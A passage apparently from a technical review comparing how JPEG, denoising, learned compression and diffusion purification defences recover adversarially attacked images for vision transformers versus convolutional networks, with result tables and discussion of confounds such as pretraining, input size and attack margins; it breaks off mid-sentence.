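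Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern on clean images. ConViT, whose attention layers can act like convolutions, and Swin and Twins, which work at several resolutions, were about as accurate as ViT-B on low frequencies and more accurate on high ones. All three use self-attention. Training also made a difference. When Bai and colleagues trained ViT-B on images with added high-frequency adversarial perturbations, it became better at using fine detail, and its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.0 to 83.0 percent. Low-frequency perturbations gave no improvement. A plain ViT's weakness at high frequencies therefore depends partly on its training. The hybrids in the filter tests also differed from the plain transformers in their pretraining.

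### The hybrid that does not fit

ViT-Res-16 fits this explanation poorly. It contains more convolution than any other hybrid tested, yet JPEG compression restored the correct classification for only 42.5 percent of its attacked images, and median smoothing did so for almost none.

ViT-Res-16's input size may account for some of this. It takes images 384 pixels wide, while the others' standard size is 224. The same photograph is 1.7 times larger in each direction, but the median filter's window is still 3×3 pixels and JPEG still works in blocks of 8×8. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the small version repeat about every 7 in the large one, where JPEG's rounding is much finer. The attacker can also change 2.9 times as many pixels by up to 4 grey levels each, which makes the largest possible perturbation 1.7 times larger in the L2 norm. Aldahdooh and colleagues left ViT-Res-16 out of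 several comparisons of image quality because of its different size, but kept it in the filter tests.

It is also unclear how ViT-Res-16 was trained. Aldahdooh and colleagues list all their hybrids as trained from scratch on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, but Shao and colleagues list what appears to be the same model as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, like the plain ViTs. Running T2T-ViT-14 or ResNet50 on 384-pixel images with the same filters would show how much image size matters.

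VGG16's poor recovery is hard to explain only by how the network takes in its image. VGG16 consists of small overlapping convolutions followed by three fully connected layers, with no patches or attention. It still recovered much worse than either T2T-ViT, so overlapping windows can't be sufficient for a good recovery rate. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute VGG16's weakness under attack to its lower accuracy on clean images, which may also be why it copes poorly with filtered ones.

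Patches alone do not seem to be enough to make these defences work poorly. In the filtered PGD tests, fine perturbations fooled MLP-Mixer, which has patches but no attention, nearly as often as they fooled the ResNets. Networks with either plain patches or self-attention, but not both, remained sensitive to fine patterns, while the plain ViTs, which have both, were much less sensitive. The combination could be the cause if attention layers make little use of fine detail unless earlier layers have already picked it out. None of the side-by-side filter tests included MLP-Mixer, so it is unknown whether JPEG would help it as much as these results suggest.

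### Changing only the first layer

The cleanest way to test the role of patches is to give a ResNet non-overlapping patches and change nothing else. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) does this with a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, as one step in converting it into a ConvNeXt. Accuracy under an L∞ attack at ε = 4 fell only slightly, from 28.1 to 27.4 percent, but accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 2, measured on 0-to-1 pixel values, more than doubled, from 16.7 to 35.4 percent.

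The first layer alone can therefore change which perturbations a network is sensitive to, even without attention. This result doesn't carry over directly to the filter tests, because ConvNeXt's patches are 4 pixels wide instead of 16, training on attacked images changes what a network relies on, and Croce and Hein didn't filter the input images. But the modified ResNet would be ideal for a JPEG test. If non-overlapping patches are the cause, its recovery rate should be well below that of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way.

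The position of the patches could matter as well as their size. *RGB no more* (2022), which feeds JPEG coefficients directly into transformers, notes that four 8×8 blocks make up one 16×16 patch. With the default colour settings, one block of colour values also covers exactly one patch. When the block and patch grids line up, JPEG's rounding in one patch never affects the contents of another, whereas a ResNet's windows straddle the block edges.

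The success of an attack confined to a single square can depend on how the square lines up with the patch grid. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) cites a finding by Gu and colleagues that moving a finished adversarial square by one pixel can sharply reduce its success against a ViT. Croce and Hein showed that misalignment does not protect the model when the square is optimised for its position. Squares optimised to lie across four patches fooled DeiT-S on every image, as aligned squares did. No one appears to have tested whether the alignment of JPEG's blocks with a transformer's patches affects the defence.

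## Whether transformers only need a stronger filter

Even if perturbations against a plain transformer are coarser than those against a ResNet, a stronger version of the same filter might still remove them. JPEG compression at Q = 65 or Q = 25 would then be enough for attacks on a ResNet, and attacks on a ViT would only need heavier compression. Several results suggest this, though stronger filtering has drawbacks.

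### JPEG at eight strengths

Räber and colleagues repeated their iFGSM attack on Imagenette with eight JPEG settings. The attacker ignored the filter, as in the main comparison. The table gives accuracies in percent. (The paper labels these budgets as L2 norms, but the figures match its L∞ results.)

| Quality | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, ε = 4 | ResNet50, ε = 8 | ResNet50, ε = 12 | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, ε = 4 | ViT-B/16, ε = 8 | ViT-B/16, ε = 12 |
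|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.8 | 34.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 | 99.9 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 75 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 82.4 | 62.2 | 99.9 | 25.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 61.3 | 15.9 | 3.3 |
| 35 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 95.5 | 99.9 | 78.6 | 32.9 | 11.0 |
| 25 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 56.1 | 26.4 |
| 15 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 99.6 | 95.8 | 84.5 | 63.6 |
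| 10 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

ResNet50 remained seriously vulnerable only at Q = 75 and Q = 95. At Q = 50 and below, its accuracy was at least 91 percent at every budget. The transformer's accuracy kept rising as the compression grew stronger. At ε = 12 it was 3 percent at Q = 50, 26 percent at Q = 25 and 85 percent at Q = 10.

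The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the quality setting. At Q = 25, which the main tests used, ResNet50 led by 42 points at ε = 8 and 71 points at ε = 12. At Q = 10, it would have led by 5 and 12 points. Moving from Q = 25 to Q = 10 lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points for ResNet50 and 0.6 points for the transformer.

The results for the two networks nearly coincide if one compares ViT-B/16 at Q = 15 with ResNet50 at Q = 75. The accuracies are then 95.8 and 96.1 percent at ε = 4, 84.5 and 82.4 percent at ε = 8, and 63.6 and 62.2 percent at ε = 12. With libjpeg-turbo's scaling, the quantisation steps at Q = 15 are about 6.7 times as large as at Q = 75. On a flat block, JPEG at Q = 75 is certain to delete a change within ε = 4 in only 3 of the 64 brightness coefficients. At Q = 15 it is certain to do so in 52. (Räber and colleagues used a differentiable approximation of JPEG, so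 this arithmetic fits their experiment only roughly.)

Stronger compression cannot fully close the gap between the transformer and ResNet50. At ε = 8, the transformer's best result at any setting is 92.5 percent, whereas ResNet50 reaches 96.3 percent at the much milder Q = 50. Below Q = 10, compression damages images so much that both networks start to misclassify clean ones.

### Learned compression

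In learned compression, neural networks replace JPEG's fixed transform. One network, the encoder, turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers, which the software rounds and stores. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. Training on photographs adjusts both networks to minimise

R + λD,

where R is the estimated file size, D is the distortion of the rebuilt image, and λ sets the balance. A small λ gives small files and strong compression.

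Räber and colleagues tested two such systems. ELIC is designed for speed and small files. HiFiC adds a third network during training, which learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, while the decoder learns to produce images that this network classifies as real. As a result, HiFiC can fill in realistic texture where the file no longer contains the original detail.

ViT-B/16 classified 98, 97 and 95 percent of attacked images correctly at ε = 4, 8 and 12 when ELIC compressed them first. With HiFiC it classified 99, 98 and 97 percent correctly, compared with 90, 56 and 26 percent with JPEG at Q = 25. The transformer did slightly better with HiFiC than ResNet50, which scored 97, 96 and 96 percent, mainly because HiFiC lowered ResNet50's accuracy on clean images to 97.5 percent and the transformer's only to 99.5 percent.

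Räber and colleagues conclude that learned compression is a better defence than JPEG. But the learned compressors they chose also compress images far more than JPEG does. On ImageNet pictures, JPEG at Q = 25 uses 0.78 bits per pixel, ELIC 0.14 and HiFiC 0.15. They also tested milder versions, which allows a comparison at similar file sizes. In this table, a higher number after ELIC means milder compression, and accuracies are in percent.

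| Compression | Bits per pixel | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, ε = 8 | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, Q = 25 | 0.78 | 99.8 | 56.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| ELIC 0450 | 0.69 | 99.9 | 21.2 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| JPEG, Q = 10 | 0.48 | 99.2 | 92.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| HiFiC, medium | 0.43 | 99.9 | 92.1 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| ELIC 0150 | 0.42 | 99.9 | 67.5 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| JPEG, Q = 5 | 0.35 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
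| HiFiC, low | 0.15 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 96.5 |
| ELIC 0016 | 0.14 | 99.3 | 96.8 | 98.3 | 97.9 |

At similar file sizes, ELIC protected the transformer less well than JPEG, and HiFiC did about as well as JPEG. This makes sense because a more efficient codec preserves more of its input, including the perturbation, for the same number of bits. The mildest ELIC setting also reproduces the gap between the two networks, with 93 percent for ResNet50 and 21 percent for the transformer, so replacing JPEG's fixed transform with a learned one is not enough to close it.

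The learned systems have the advantage of compressing very strongly while keeping the picture recognisable to the classifier. JPEG at Q = 5 still uses more than twice as many bits as the strongest HiFiC, yet it lowers the transformer's clean accuracy by 6 points. The extra computation is modest. On one graphics card, classifying an image with ResNet50 took 5 milliseconds without a filter, 8 with JPEG and 14 with either learned system.

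Repeating JPEG compression at a fixed setting should do little to strengthen the filter. After one pass every coefficient is already a multiple of its quantisation step, so a second pass mostly rounds each one to the value it already has. Consistent with this, ResNet50's clean accuracy on Imagenette stayed at 99.4 percent from 2 to 50 passes at Q = 25. Learned compression systems keep changing the image. After three passes, the strongest HiFiC setting had made one picture much brighter and removed most of its colour, and ELIC had added black and red artefacts. Räber and colleagues attacked repeated compression only with gradients that passed through it, so their tests cannot show whether repetition narrows the gap between transformers and convolutional networks under defence-unaware attacks.

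### Filters that keep edges

Aldahdooh and colleagues tried two denoising methods alongside median smoothing and JPEG, and both worked much better for plain transformers.

Non-local means replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels in a 23×23 window, giving the most weight to those whose surrounding 7×7 patches are most similar to its own. If 25 patches match equally well and their perturbations are independent, averaging reduces a perturbation of 4 grey levels to about 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a perturbation that is the same throughout the window.

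Total variation minimisation looks for an image y that stays close to the attacked image x′ but has less variation between neighbouring pixels. It minimises

½ Σ (y − x′)² + λ Σ |∇y|,

where ∇y is the local change in brightness and λ the strength. For a round spot of radius r on a flat background, the solution lowers the spot's contrast by 2λ/r. Aldahdooh and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which is 25.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A spot 8 pixels across would then lose about 13 grey levels. That is enough to erase a spot made by an attack with ε = 4, while a part of the object with a contrast of 100 would keep most of it. JPEG at Q = 65, by contrast, keeps a 4-level brightening of a whole 8×8 block.

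The table gives the results in percent for the same PGD attack as before, with ε = 4.

| Network | Error after non-local means | Error after total variation | Recovery, non-local means | Recovery, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 43.8 | 62.0 | 56.2 | 38.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 64.1 | 41.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 33.2 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 41.4 |
| ViT-Res-16 | 12.3 | 34.1 | 87.7 | 65.9 |
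| T2T-ViT-14 | 22.8 | 24.3 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 18.1 | 21.2 | 81.9 | 78.8 |
| TNT-S | 27.1 | 34.2 | 72.9 | 65.8 |
| ResNet50 | 26.9 | 26.3 | 73.1 | 73.7 |
| ResNeXt50 | 29.4 | 25.4 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| VGG16 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 45.0 | 42.3 |

ResNet50's lead over ViT-B/16 was 62 points with JPEG, 32 with total variation minimisation and 9 with non-local means. With 1,000 images, the 9-point lead has a margin of error of about ±4 points. The difference between ViT-L/16 and ResNeXt50 after non-local means is too small to distinguish from chance.

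ViT-Res-16 had the highest recovery rate of all ten networks after non-local means filtering. This fits the suggestion that its larger input images made JPEG compression and median smoothing less effective.

Aldahdooh and colleagues say these two methods try to restore the original image while preserving its global structure and contours. Preserving structure can't be the whole reason, because JPEG also preserves coarse structure and transformers recognise clean JPEG images well. A more likely reason is that what the two methods remove doesn't depend on frequency alone. They can remove a faint pattern several pixels wide while leaving a strong edge next to it. This would include the patterns with periods of about 4 to 14 pixels that JPEG can let through.

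ViT-B/16 still misclassified more than half of the images after total variation minimisation. One weakness of this method is that it penalises only the total rise and fall in brightness. Where brightness rises steadily along a line, as it often does in photographs, that total depends only on the values at the two ends, so a perturbation that never reverses the rise adds nothing to the penalty.

A single scale of strength doesn't describe these filters well. JPEG, non-local means and total variation minimisation recovered 72, 73 and 74 percent of images for ResNet50, but 10, 64 and 42 percent for ViT-B/16. The filters could still differ in strength and give ResNet50 similar recovery if the stronger ones also reduced its accuracy on clean images more. Without accuracies for filtered clean images, this comparison can't separate the effect of filter type from that of strength.

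Another test cropped 2 pixels from each side of the image and stretched it back to its original size. This very mild change recovered 13 percent of images for ResNet50 and 4 percent for ViT-B/16.

### Covering the perturbation with noise

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer a stronger kind of cleaning. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure that first adds noise to the attacked image x′:

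x(t) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · η.

Here η is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

Suppose α = 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 57 grey levels, while a perturbation of 4 levels shrinks to 3.6. Noise hides fine perturbations better than coarse ones, because a pattern spread over many pixels adds up faster than random noise does. After shrinking, a 4-level brightening of an 8×8 block changes the block's coarsest DCT coefficient by 29 in one colour channel, which is half the typical noise in that coefficient. For a 16×16 block the change equals the typical noise, and for larger areas it exceeds it. This amount of noise can therefore hide some block-sized changes that JPEG passes, but not the coarsest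 ones.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise destroys the content that identifies the object, so the best t is a compromise, like the best JPEG quality.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" tested DiffPure on ImageNet with convolutional networks and DeiT-S. DiffPure's largest gain over adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images, was 7.68 percentage points, for DeiT-S under AutoAttack. The attacks computed gradients through the purifier, so they were much harder to stop than those in the filter tests. This gain doesn't show that purification works better for DeiT-S than for a ResNet, because it also depends on how well adversarial training worked for each network.

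Later work suggests that plain transformers remain difficult to defend. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) tested a new purifier against an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. The new purifier raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 16.6 to 34.1 percent, while three ResNet-type networks gained between 5 and 7 points. With the same purifier, Swin-B's accuracy was 53.9 percent and ConvNeXt's was 49.1 percent. Swin-B is also a transformer, so networks with self-attention don't all score as low as ViT-B/16. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes another attack designed to get past diffusion purifiers and includes DeiT-S among the networks tested.

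Purification can also smooth an image too much. *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers* (2023) put three variants of a diffusion purifier in front of a ViT. The best reached about 85 percent accuracy under PGD, and the other two about 61 percent. But when the researchers added a purifier to SEViT, a transformer with its own defence, accuracy on attacked images fell. They attribute the drop to the loss of details that the classifier needs.

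One response is to vary the strength within an image. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer that uses a noise level of 0.4 in the regions the model attends to most and 0.2 elsewhere.

### What filtering does to clean images

On ImageNet, JPEG compression reduces accuracy on clean images less for transformers than for convolutional networks. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, JPEG at Q = 25 lowered accuracy by 9 points for ViT-B/16 and 10 for ViT-L/16, compared with 14 for ResNet-50 and 13 for ResNet-18. These results therefore give no sign that greater damage to clean images explains part of the gap between the two, or that it rules out a stronger filter for transformers.

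The evidence on median smoothing is thinner. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, combined random resizing, median smoothing and JPEG to protect transformers that save computation by discarding unimportant tokens. The attacks they wanted to stop make such a network keep more tokens and so run more slowly. On 500 clean ImageNet images, DeiT-Small was 83.5 percent accurate without the filters. The defence lowered this as follows:

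- 79.1 percent with resizing by up to 5 percent, a 3×3 median and JPEG at Q = 90
- 76.5 percent with resizing by up to 10 percent, a 3×3 median and JPEG at Q = 75
- 51.4 percent with resizing by up to 30 percent, a 7×7 median and JPEG at Q = 30

The mildest combination lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the 3×3 median filter in it probably does too little damage to a transformer's accuracy on its own to explain the recovery rates of 3 to 4 percent in the 2021 test. The strongest combination lowered accuracy by 32 points, so solving the problem with a larger median window and heavy JPEG would sacrifice a lot of accuracy.

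ImageNet-C gives a broader but less direct comparison. This benchmark applies artificial corruptions to images, including several kinds of blur, JPEG compression, noise, fog and snow. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101 trained only on the usual ImageNet classes had almost the same accuracy on clean images, about 78 percent. Averaged over all corruptions, the transformer scored 52.2 percent and the ResNet 50.2. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 and a wide ResNet-50 both reached 84 percent on clean images, but on corrupted images the transformer scored 65.8 percent and the ResNet 59.9. Pretraining therefore seems to account for much of the transformers' advantage. Benz and colleagues found a similar average advantage, which was larger for zoom blur than for Gaussian noise.

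Transformers aren't always more robust to blur than convolutional networks. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify cell types in microscope images 40 pixels wide. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over all classes. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1.6 lowered a small ViT's score from 0.92 to 0.60 and a small ResNet's from 0.55 to 0.44. The ViT still scored higher, but it lost 35 percent of its score while the ResNet lost 20 percent.

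The paper's discussion describes the transformers' drops as the steepest, but its abstract describes robustness to blur as comparable across architectures. For the ViT and the ResNet, the figures fit the discussion better. However, the blur was extreme for such small images, equivalent to σ = 9 on an image 224 pixels wide. The ResNet had also learned the task much less well, so it may never have used the fine detail that the blur removed. Blur tolerance depends on the task as well as the architecture, so the ImageNet results may not hold for images of cells.

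### How much of the gap strength explains

A fair test of filter strength would give each network the strongest filter it can use for the same loss of clean accuracy. In the Imagenette JPEG sweep, clean accuracy is 99.6 percent for ResNet50 at Q = 25 and for ViT-B/16 at Q = 15. At those settings, ResNet50 leads by 14 points at ε = 8 and 34 points at ε = 12. Adjusting the strength this way removes about two thirds of the gap seen with both networks at Q = 25 when ε = 8, and half of it when ε = 12. Using Q = 10 for the transformer would lower its clean accuracy by another 0.4 points and reduce the gaps to 6 and 12 points.

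These accuracy losses are small because Imagenette's ten classes are so easy to tell apart. They would be larger on ImageNet. If the transformer still needed Q = 15 to match a ResNet at Q = 75, it would lose more than the 9 points that ViT-B/16 already loses at Q = 25. SHIELD's ResNet lost less than 3 points at Q = 60 and should lose even less at Q = 75. Still, in Guesmi and Shafique's small ImageNet test, lowering Q from 75 to 50 helped ViT-B/16 far more than ResNet-v2-50 under PGD.

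Insufficient compression explains much of the gap in the JPEG tests and practically all of it with HiFiC on Imagenette, but it doesn't explain why transformers need more compression. A possible reason lies in JPEG's quantisation table, where the step for the finest brightness coefficient at Q = 75 is 50, close to the step of 53 for the coarsest one at Q = 15. If attacks on ResNets depended on fine coefficients and attacks on ViTs on coarse ones, ResNets would need about Q = 75 and ViTs about Q = 15 for equal protection, as they did on Imagenette.

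The match could be a coincidence, since real perturbations use many coefficients at once. Replacing JPEG's table with one that uses the same step for every coefficient would test this. If the transformer's disadvantage comes from JPEG's gentler treatment of coarse patterns, the two networks should then need similar steps. If the transformer still needs much larger steps, it must be more sensitive to the part of the perturbation that remains.

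## Whether training and test set-up explain the difference

The ResNets and plain transformers in the filter tests differed in training data and training methods as well as architecture. Each network faced an attack computed from its own gradients, which may have worked better on some networks than on others. The tests also included very few networks of each kind. A sceptic could argue that differences in pretraining or attack strength explain the results just as well as architecture does.

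### Pretraining on ImageNet-21k

For the 2021 test, Aldahdooh and colleagues list only the plain transformers as pretrained on ImageNet-21k. After JPEG compression, these networks recovered at most 12 percent of their attacked images, while the others recovered at least 26 percent. Either pretraining or architecture could explain this gap. The researchers did not match the training data because an earlier study had attributed the robustness of transformers to their architecture rather than to pretraining, but that study used no filters.

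The networks also differ in size, but their recovery rates after JPEG compression do not consistently rise or fall with size. The rate was 8 percent for ViT-S/16 (49 million parameters), 76 percent for T2T-ViT-24 (64 million) and 26 percent for VGG16 (138 million).

The 2025 tests in *Keep It Real*, by Räber, Aczel and colleagues, help to separate pretraining from architecture. They used PyTorch's IMAGENET1K_V2 weights for ResNet50 and IMAGENET1K_V1 weights for ViT-B/16. According to PyTorch's *vit_b_16* documentation, the transformer's weights were trained from scratch with a modified version of DeiT's recipe, which uses only ImageNet. ResNet50 still led by 29 points after JPEG compression at ε = 4, so the gap can appear without ImageNet-21k pretraining.

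Räber and colleagues report only that both networks in their Imagenette study came from PyTorch with pretrained ImageNet weights. Both networks scored about 80 percent on ImageNet, so the ResNet50 probably used PyTorch's newer weights, which score 80.9 percent, rather than the older ones, which score 76.1 percent (*How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives*, 2021). Accuracy alone can't identify the transformer's weights, because the default set scores 81.1 percent and an alternative set with extra pretraining scores 81.9 percent.

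Guesmi and Shafique's small test supports the same conclusion, since DeiT-S also did far worse than ResNet-v2-50 under the PGD attack with JPEG compression at quality 75.

Pretraining may still make the gap larger. In Paul and Chen's experiments, a large ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k was much less sensitive to added waves than an ordinary ResNet-50. If JPEG also helped such a ResNet less, part of the 62-point gap in the 2021 test would be due to pretraining, but none of the side-by-side tests included a ResNet pretrained this way.

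### What matched training changed without a filter

The best-known argument that training explains the difference comes from Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (This is not the group that wrote the 2022 paper on high-frequency components.) They objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B of about 86 million, and had trained the two on different datasets, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation (random changes to the training images). They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy on clean images was 76.9 percent for ResNet-50 and 76.8 percent for DeiT-S.

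Under AutoAttack with a budget of about a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S kept 22.1 percent accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8. At ε = 4, the budget of the 2021 filter test, both fell to zero. To compare them at that budget, Bai and colleagues used adversarial training. The results, in percent, were:

| Network | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
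| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

An activation function is the nonlinear step between a network's layers. ReLU sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU is a smooth version that transformers usually use. Switching ResNet-50 from ReLU to GELU raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 9 points and removed the transformer's advantage.

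The training was less closely matched than the paper's summary implies. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, adversarial training collapsed. The transformer's strong augmentation also made ResNet-50's training unstable. Training DeiT-S with the CNN recipe lowered its accuracy under PGD to 31.9 percent, about the level of the ReLU ResNet. The two networks that tie in the table have the same activation function, but each was trained in the way that suited it.

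An experiment with ordinary training shows a larger effect. When the attacker could replace up to a tenth of the image with four textured patches, DeiT-S kept 47.7 percent accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7 percent. Bai and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels. Its accuracy rose to 49.1 percent, and to 52.4 percent with a second kind of augmentation. Changing the training recipe can thus change the same architecture's accuracy on a robustness test by more than 30 points.

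Bai and colleagues measured how easily attacks succeed, but did not test whether blurring or JPEG compression can undo a successful attack. Their results still make it risky to attribute the difference in how well these defences work to architecture when the models were trained differently.

Transformers still had an advantage on artificially corrupted images, where DeiT-S outperformed ResNet-50 without extra pretraining. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) found the same after training every network with DeiT's standard 300-epoch recipe. These corruptions include blur and JPEG artefacts, so better tolerance of them should help a transformer when a defence blurs or compresses its input.

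### CNNs that recover badly

VGG16 also does not fit a strict division between transformers and CNNs. In the 2021 test, the median filter was almost as useless for it as for the plain transformers, and VGG16's recovery rate after JPEG compression was 26 percent, closer to ViT-L/16's 12 percent than to ResNet50's 72 percent.

Results with the other filters suggest that VGG16 fails for a different reason. Non-local means worked fairly well for ViT-B/16 but gave VGG16 the lowest recovery rate of the ten networks. A plain transformer recovers well with some filters and badly with others, whereas VGG16 recovers fewer than half of its images with every filter. The test images may have put VGG16 at a disadvantage, because it was the least accurate network and so probably classified many of the shared images correctly by only a small margin.

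*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that, among networks that label every pixel of an image, those built on ResNet-101 resisted the FGSM attack better than those built on VGG-16. The test did not filter the images, but the result is another reason not to treat ResNets as representative of all CNNs.

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, by Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, reports an even sharper contrast among CNNs. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels. The researchers attacked both networks and ResNet50 with FGSM and tried six filters as defences. For each filter, the table uses the best setting for ResNet50 and gives recovery rates in percent at the smallest attack budget, ε = 0.001 on a scale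 from −1 to 1.

| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer grey levels (4 bits) | 52.23 | 16.30 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian blur, then JPEG | 31.21 | 25.99 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 29.09 | 17.62 | 0.40 |
| Median, 5×5 | 22.08 | 13.22 | 0.00 |
| JPEG, Q = 50 | 22.08 | 18.28 | 0.60 |
| Shrink to half size and enlarge | 15.71 | 5.51 | 0.40 |

EfficientNetB0 never recovered more than 0.6 percent at any budget or setting. It still classified 80 percent of clean images correctly after JPEG compression at Q = 50, so damage to the clean image can't explain the low recovery. Mukta and colleagues conclude that the architecture is responsible, but note that they tested only three networks and one family of attacks.

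The EfficientNetB0 result may be a fault in the experiment. The paper reports a constant peak signal-to-noise ratio of 4.56 decibels for this network's attacked images, which corresponds to a typical difference of 151 grey levels from the clean images, far more than any budget in the test allows. Mukta and colleagues attribute the figure to the network's internal input scaling and leave it out of their comparison of image quality. But if the attacked images also reached the network on the wrong scale, that would explain why it misclassified nearly all of them at every budget and with every filter. Confirming this suspicion would require the attack code and the input range that the Keras version of EfficientNetB0 expects.

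The budgets for the other two networks also seem to differ. ResNet50's distortion at ε = 0.05 is 26.28 decibels, the same as MobileNetV2's at ε = 0.1, so ResNet50's perturbations were apparently twice as large at the same stated budget. That would have made the test harder for ResNet50, so it can't explain ResNet50's lead.

In the *Feature Squeezing* tests, a median filter recovered far more Carlini-Wagner images than FGSM images. This contradicts Mukta and colleagues, who treat FGSM as the weakest attack and expect filters to do worse against any stronger one. The network in those tests was MobileNet, which also uses depthwise-separable convolutions, so these convolutions alone are unlikely to make a median filter fail.

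### How far past the boundary an attack goes

One attack can be much easier for a filter to undo than another, even when both succeed on every image. The difference lies in the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, and is negative when the network is wrong. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* explains that JPEG works as a defence because it removes the parts of a perturbation that pushed the image across the decision boundary, which restores some of the margin.

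Let m₀ be the clean margin and d the distance past zero to which the attack pushes it, so the attack lowers the margin by m₀ + d. If a filter cancels a share r of that drop and does no damage of its own, the filtered margin is

m₀ − (1 − r)(m₀ + d),

which is positive when r > d/(m₀ + d).

Suppose two networks both have a clean margin of 10. Attacks lower the first network's margin to −1 and the second's to −20, so both attacks count as successes without a filter. To restore the correct prediction, a filter has to cancel about 9 percent of the drop for the first network and about 67 percent for the second. A filter that cancels half the drop raises the first margin to 4.5 but the second only to −5.

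A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops when the image is barely past the decision boundary (d ≈ 0), so cancelling almost any part of the drop is enough to restore the correct label. This is consistent with JPEG's success against the attack on Imagenette. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network is wrong, so d can be large. If PGD pushes images further past the boundary on a ViT than on a ResNet, JPEG will recover fewer images for the ViT even if it removes the same share of both perturbations.

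The published success rates can't rule this out, because they don't measure how far the attack pushed images past the decision boundary. In the 2021 test, PGD fooled T2T-ViT-14 and ViT-S/16 on 99.9 percent of images each, yet JPEG compression recovered far more of them for T2T-ViT-14.

Attacks with the same budget can also produce perturbations of different sizes. The PGD attack used by Aldahdooh and colleagues took at most ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel reached the limit only if all ten steps moved it the same way. At ε = 4, a pixel with seven steps up and three down ends up only 1.6 grey levels from its original value. An attack whose gradients keep changing sign therefore leaves a smaller perturbation. At ε = 1, the total perturbation was larger for ViT-S/16 than for the other networks with the same input size, and image quality was lower.

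However, ViT-S/16 had the lowest recovery rate after JPEG even though it was also the hardest network to fool at that budget. An attack on a network that is hard to fool should push images less far past the boundary, making them easier to recover. VGG16 fits the margin explanation better, since it was the easiest to fool and probably had small clean margins.

### Whether the attacks on ResNet50 were weak

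A more specific doubt concerns the weights used in the 2025 tests. PyTorch's newer recipe trains ResNet50 for 600 epochs with label smoothing and several kinds of augmentation. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over all classes. With 1,000 classes, the training loss is lowest when the correct class's score is higher than each of the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows.

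*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that label smoothing defeats most gradient-based attacks but doesn't make a network truly robust, because larger steps, restarts and different starting points get past it. This is called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist near the image but the gradient is a poor guide to them. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) produced gradient masking on purpose by combining label smoothing with single-step adversarial training and a large random start.

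Several of the unfiltered results of Räber and colleagues look like gradient masking on ResNet50:

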